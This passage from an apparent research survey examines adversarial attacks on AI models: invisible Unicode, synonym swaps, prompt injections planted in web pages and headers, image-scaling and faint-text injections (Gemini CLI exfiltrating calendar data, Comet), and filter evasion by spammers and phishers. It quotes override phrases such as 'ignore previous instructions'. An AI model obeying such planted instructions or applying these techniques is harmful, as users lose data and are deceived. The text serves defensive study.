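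The defence is also simple, because a service can remove the characters before the text reaches the model. Graves recommends this but warns against deleting every invisible character, because some Indian scripts and combined emoji depend on such characters. A filter can instead look for the long or unusual sequences that an attack needs. It should not rely on what one screen shows. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. It found 130 with no visible effect, but notes that some of these may show up in other browsers or editors.

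### Small changes that readers notice

Replacing a few words changes far fewer tokens than inserting thousands of invisible characters, but people often notice it. The main experiments concern attacks on classifiers that label reviews positive or negative. The attacker swaps words for supposed synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. One example changes "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction".

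In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) showed people a mixture of original and altered sentences from film reviews and asked which ones a computer had changed. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people a similar question about reviews of up to 50 words. They used nine attacks, while Morris and colleagues used one for this task.

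| Study | Altered texts called altered | Originals called altered | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 57% | 18.6% | 1.07 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | 60.3% | 21.4% | 1.05 |

The d′ values, calculated from the two rates, are close to each other and slightly higher than the 0.88 for M-Attack-V2 images at 8/255. In all three experiments, people knew that some items were altered and judged them without the original beside them. Dyrmishi and colleagues also told participants that a program had replaced some words, so their figures probably overstate what a casual reader would notice.

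The attacks also often changed the meaning. Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved it, on a scale where 4 out of 5 means "agree". One attack averaged 3.28 and the other 2.70. Participants in the later study judged whether each review was positive or negative. Their answers differed from the original label for 28% of altered reviews, but also for 11% of unaltered ones, so the attacks account for only part of the 28%. Results varied widely among the nine attacks. For two of them, people matched the original label only 55% of the time, little better than guessing, while for four others they did about as well as on unaltered reviews.

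Changing a text's meaning undermines the experiment, because a classifier should change its answer when a favourable review becomes unfavourable. Morris and colleagues therefore tightened the automatic limits on word and sentence similarity until readers agreed, on average, that the meaning had survived, and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. Attack success fell from 87% to 11% on film reviews, and by at least 71 percentage points on all five data sets. People's accuracy at spotting altered sentences fell from 69% to 59%, where guessing would give 50%.

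This fall is far larger than the one for PRS under the perplexity filter. The attacker here could only swap words for near-synonyms, whereas PRS could still add a string of nonsense. A better search method that queried the classifier more than 100 times as often raised success on film reviews only to 12%. That is fairly good evidence that this classifier resists careful synonym swaps, but it doesn't cover whole-sentence paraphrases, which Morris and colleagues left for later research.

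Capping the number of altered words would be a crude way to limit an attack's effect on human readers. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people grew more suspicious as the number of changed words rose, but the number had no effect on whether they still gave the review its original label. Clarity of meaning predicted suspicion better. People judged 87% of the altered texts they found unclear to be computer-altered, but only 26% of those they found very clear, not much more than the 21% for unaltered texts.

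## What attackers do against deployed systems

Researchers built nearly all the attacks described so far, and most set their own limits. People who attack deployed systems for their own purposes have left evidence in web pages, spam images and phishing sites. They seldom tried to keep their changes small. Many hid their changes from visitors, and others left them in plain view.

### Instructions planted in web pages

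In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) measured how common the attack is by searching 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The addresses came from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the researchers added records from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines. Of the 31,206 matches, 15,387 were genuine instructions to AI systems. The rest were harmless, for example tutorials about prompt injection.

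Such instructions were rare in the Common Crawl data, appearing on about one page in 124,000, and very few were visible to visitors. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of them. The most common was a command for an AI system to ignore its instructions and return random numbers.

| Where the instruction was | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In a part of the page that browsers never display | 10,779 | 70% |
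| In the displayed part, but hidden from view | 2,703 | 18% |
| In the displayed part and visible | 236 | 1.5% |
| Gone or unreachable when the team checked | 1,669 | 11% |

The parts that browsers never display include comments in the page's code, data meant for search engines, and headers, which contain technical information that a server sends before the page. Headers contained about half of all the instructions.

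Together, the first two rows give the paper's figure of 87% not visible to visitors, which may be slightly too high. The team counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum for comfortable reading in accessibility guidelines, so some of it may only have been hard to read. The 70% does not depend on that threshold.

Site owners who want to keep scrapers away hide instructions because the text would look odd on the page, not to deceive visitors. In the Common Crawl data, the site's own operator had written 81% of the instructions, and many had a defensive aim. Across the whole collection, 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to reveal automated visitors, for instance by asking any AI filling in a form to include a particular word. Some instructions had both aims, so these two groups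 make up at most 47% of the total. Khodayari and colleagues class requests for random output as offensive, but site owners may also use them to keep scrapers away. Only 13 instructions were meant to extract secrets, while 1,521 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, website or person.

The team then tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models. They gave each model the page in four formats, asked it to summarise the page, and checked whether it followed the planted instruction instead. The models did so in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup that would show an instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks like part of the article. The two commercial models complied in 0.6% of trials and pointed out the injection in 25%.

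These low rates are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. The team drew the 100 instructions at random, and a model sees an instruction in a header only if it receives the server's raw response. When the page was supplied in another format, some models may never have received the instruction. The summarising task also gave the models no tools to misuse. In *VPI-Bench*, where researchers wrote the instructions to suit the agent's task, some agents followed them on almost every shopping page.

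### Rising numbers and little sophistication

In April 2026, Google described its scan of Common Crawl, which searched for known phrases, then applied an AI classifier and finally human review. Google compared several snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not give the number of cases, so the increase may be from a small base.

Most of the injections Google found were pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. One was meant to send agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a few attempts to steal data or delete a user's files, but these looked like experiments or pranks by individual website authors. It saw little use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. The archive it searched leaves out most social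 media. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, is more alarmed and calls the technique "actively weaponized". Its cases include attempts to trigger unauthorised payments, leak sensitive information and promote a phishing site in search results. In December 2025, it reported a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI advertising reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 believes this was the first known real attempt of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed reviewer.

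The two assessments differ partly because Google surveyed the web in general, while Unit 42 described what it found on malicious sites. There could easily be a few serious criminals among a much larger number of pranksters.

The glasses page had to show shoppers a convincing advertisement while giving the AI reviewer instructions, which the attacker hid from shoppers. Repeating the instructions 24 times made the change to the page larger, but the page looked no different to shoppers.

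Attackers who plant instructions in a web page generally put them where visitors won't see them, and make no effort to keep the text short or natural. Anyone who opened the page's code would immediately understand a line that begins "ignore all previous instructions". Attackers also use invisible Unicode characters, which a model receives but a screen doesn't display. A budget that counts added words would treat all of these as large changes, although an ordinary visitor sees no change.

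### Images and pages that got past filters

Attackers were evading image filters before aligned models could read images. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied pornographic images that spammers had posted on two Chinese social media sites to advertise apps and websites. From about four million images, their software picked out 4,353 that carried advertising and had got past at least one of four widely used filters. Of these, 36% had got past all four.

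The alterations were easy to see. About half of the images had added noise, a third were partly covered, a quarter were rotated and a fifth were blurred. To test such methods, the researchers added random noise to other pornographic images. If their figures refer to pixel values from 0 to 1, even the weakest noise had a typical size of about 73/255, nine times the customary limit of 8/255. Stronger noise was little better at fooling the filters.

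These spammers had no reason to look for a fainter pattern, because their audience will put up with a spoiled picture, like the people watching a pirated boxing match in Gilmer and colleagues' example. They did risk losing accounts, and by the end of August 2018 Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 accounts that had posted such images on its forum. But the spammers could post in bulk, and one image appeared 4,171 times from 251 accounts.

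For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's detector could not classify confidently. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

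Attackers can also need fewer resources when they rely on expertise rather than computation. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed a 2021 contest in which teams had to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing and needed 320 and 608 queries.

The largest of these studies covers 451,514 phishing sites from July 2021 to July 2023. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of well-known brands. For each of six detectors, they then inspected 1,000 pages it had missed. For the four that rely on logos, between 35% and 76% of the missed pages had visible differences from the genuine brand, such as an outdated logo, added text or no logo. Some of these differences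 may not have been deliberate, since a careless phisher may copy an old logo.

In the remaining cases, the logo looked similar to the genuine one. Ji and colleagues say that some of these "could indicate potential adversarial manipulation", partly because many scored only slightly below the detector's threshold. But ordinary imitations that the detector misses can also score just below it. The researchers also computed structural similarity (SSIM) for 934 of these logos, and 93% scored below 0.7. The 8/255 attack that Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured averaged 0.892. The lower scores fit redrawn, resized or cropped logos better than faint noise, although the researchers had to guess which genuine logo to compare each one with.

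Ji and colleagues also made their own altered logos and placed them on pages with misspelt web addresses. The table shows how often two of the detectors recognised these pages as phishing.

| Change to the logo | PhishIntention | Phishpedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 67.7% |
| Faint perturbation, average of five attacks | 21.0% | 58.7% |
| Visible change, average of 13 kinds | 18.6% | 53.0% |
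| Blurring | 9.2% | 32.2% |
| Removing the logo | 0.8% | 11.4% |

Removing the logo worked far better than any of the perturbations and required no knowledge of machine learning. A perturbation tailored to one of these detectors might do better than the five tested, but a phisher would have little reason to develop one while deleting a logo works this well, provided visitors still trust the page. The phishing user studies suggest that visitors accept many visible changes.

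### Whether the evidence would reveal pixel-level attacks

These studies do not establish that pixel-level attacks are unrealistic, although a limited search of reports up to late 2026 found no confirmed malicious use of optimised image or audio perturbations. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* reached a similar result in 2023, but its presentation answers the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeated that there was no concrete evidence of such attacks on intrusion detection systems, but it relied on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues and did not look for new cases.

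However, most of these studies could not have found perturbed images even if attackers were using them. A keyword search finds only text that contains the keywords. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound that leaves out instructions in images. Even a count that included those instructions would miss an image perturbed to make a model describe something else, because that image contains no instruction.

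Successful attacks are also the least likely to be reported. Apruzzese and colleagues examined only phishing pages that the detector was unsure about. The detector would have confidently classed a well-optimised page as safe, so the analysts would never have seen it. Incident databases have a related gap, because somebody has to recognise an attack before reporting it. A user who gets a wrong description of a photograph would probably assume the assistant had made an ordinary mistake.

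*Stealthy Porn* is stronger evidence because its researchers looked for this blind spot. They searched for images that had passed all four filters with almost no visible change and found none. To check whether their software would have missed such images, they made 200 with a standard attack on one of the filters. That filter passed all 200, but their software caught 196. If spammers on these sites had used similar perturbations in any number, the researchers would probably have found some.

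That result covers only spam from around 2018, and the spammers had nothing to gain from subtlety. It can't show what people would do when they need a picture to look normal while an aligned model misreads it.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, make the best case that attackers sometimes need to hide their changes to an image. They acknowledge that simpler methods often work just as well in practice. But people now ask assistants to check pictures on social media, and they see the picture next to the answer. An attacker who wants them to trust a false answer therefore has to avoid visible tampering.

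In one example, an attacker alters an image of a headline announcing an unnamed billionaire's death so that the model interprets the image as a photograph of a particular living person. When someone asks who it is, the model correctly names the person in that photograph. To people who see the headline, the model seems to have confirmed that this person has died. They would notice no mismatch, because the answer fits both the headline and the photograph.

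Zhang and colleagues used a technique that was already about a decade old to build perturbations on open models, then tried them on six commercial models. Across hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify people or accept sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. An attacker could test several versions in private and post only one that worked.

Someone who posts a picture online chooses all of its pixels, although the website may compress them afterwards. NVIDIA notes that attackers rarely have this much control, which is true when a camera takes the picture. A person spreading AI-generated pictures has control similar to that of someone posting online, and may want to evade detection software without spoiling the picture. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2026) reports that current detectors are vulnerable to adversarial examples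 under realistic conditions.

Attackers still have easier options than perturbing images. Someone who wants to spread a rumour can post a fabricated picture without misleading an assistant. Google expects planting instructions to become easier as attackers automate their work with AI agents, and making perturbations could become easier in the same way. Better defences against planted text would also give attackers more reason to try perturbations. The field evidence therefore shows which methods attackers have found worthwhile, but it is poor evidence that they will keep ignoring perturbations that work on current models.

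### When the user and the model see different pictures

Researchers have also shown that an attacker can hide an instruction in an image without keeping to a small pixel budget. Many services shrink large images before the model receives them. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits exploited this by making images that looked harmless at full size but showed a written instruction once shrunk.

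In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, one of these pictures caused the assistant to send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. It did not ask for permission because the default settings for a connected service, Zapier, approved every action in advance. The method also worked on Gemini's website and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Google's developer platform Vertex AI Studio, and the AI product Genspark. Gemini CLI showed no preview of the picture, and Vertex AI Studio showed the full-size version, so even a careful user would not have seen the version the model received.

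A norm measured on the full-size picture has the same weakness. Write x for the original picture, δ for the attacker's change and R for the software that shrinks it. The user sees x + δ, while the model receives R(x + δ). The norm of δ measures the change to the user's picture, but the attack depends on the change to the model's picture:

R(x + δ) − R(x)

Suppose R keeps one pixel in every 16 and discards the rest, and the attacker changes only the pixels that R keeps, each by 64 steps out of 255.

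| Version of the picture | Mean squared error | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Full size, seen by the user | 64²/16 = 16² | 24 dB |
| Shrunk, received by the model | 64² | 12 dB |

The full-size score is the same as if the attacker had changed every pixel by 16 steps, the usual limit for attacks on these models, but the model receives a picture in which every pixel has changed by 64. Most software blends neighbouring pixels instead of discarding them, but it can still give some pixels much more weight than others, which produces a weaker form of the same effect.

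The L∞ norm, by contrast, would be 64/255 for both versions. A limit of 16/255 on the full-size picture would rule out this change, whether or not a user would notice it. If R takes a simple weighted average of neighbouring pixels, it can't turn changes of at most 16 steps into larger ones. An L∞ limit therefore gives some protection in theory, but a real attacker doesn't have to respect it. The attacker only needs a full-size picture that looks ordinary, whether or not it resembles any particular original.

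Very faint text instead exploits a difference between what people and AI browsers can see. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025), Chaikin and Sahib tested Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. They put an instruction on a web page in faint blue letters on a yellow background, which a person would struggle to see. When a user took a screenshot and asked Comet about it, the browser extracted the text and treated it as a command. Fellou, another AI browser, could follow an instruction in plain view when the user merely asked it to open the page.

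In the Comet attack, the user and the software had the same picture, but only the software could read it easily. A pixel norm can't capture that difference. Letters 8 steps darker than a plain background and random grain of the same strength both fall within a limit of 8/255, but only the letters spell out an instruction. The attacker also wrote the whole page, so there was no clean original to compare it with. SecurityWeek's *Attackers Could Exploit AI Vision Models Using Imperceptible Image Changes* describes a related 2026 finding by Cisco researchers that a model can follow instructions in an image too degraded for a person to read.

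These were all demonstrations by researchers. Chaikin and Sahib reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it three weeks later. Keyword searches of web text would not detect criminals using the same methods, because the instructions exist only as pixels.

Trail of Bits recommends that services limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least show the user exactly what the model will receive. A preview would expose an instruction that appears only after shrinking, but it would not help with text too faint for the user to read, or when an agent is working unattended. For any kind of injected instruction, the company recommends requiring the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action, which does not depend on anyone noticing the change to the image.
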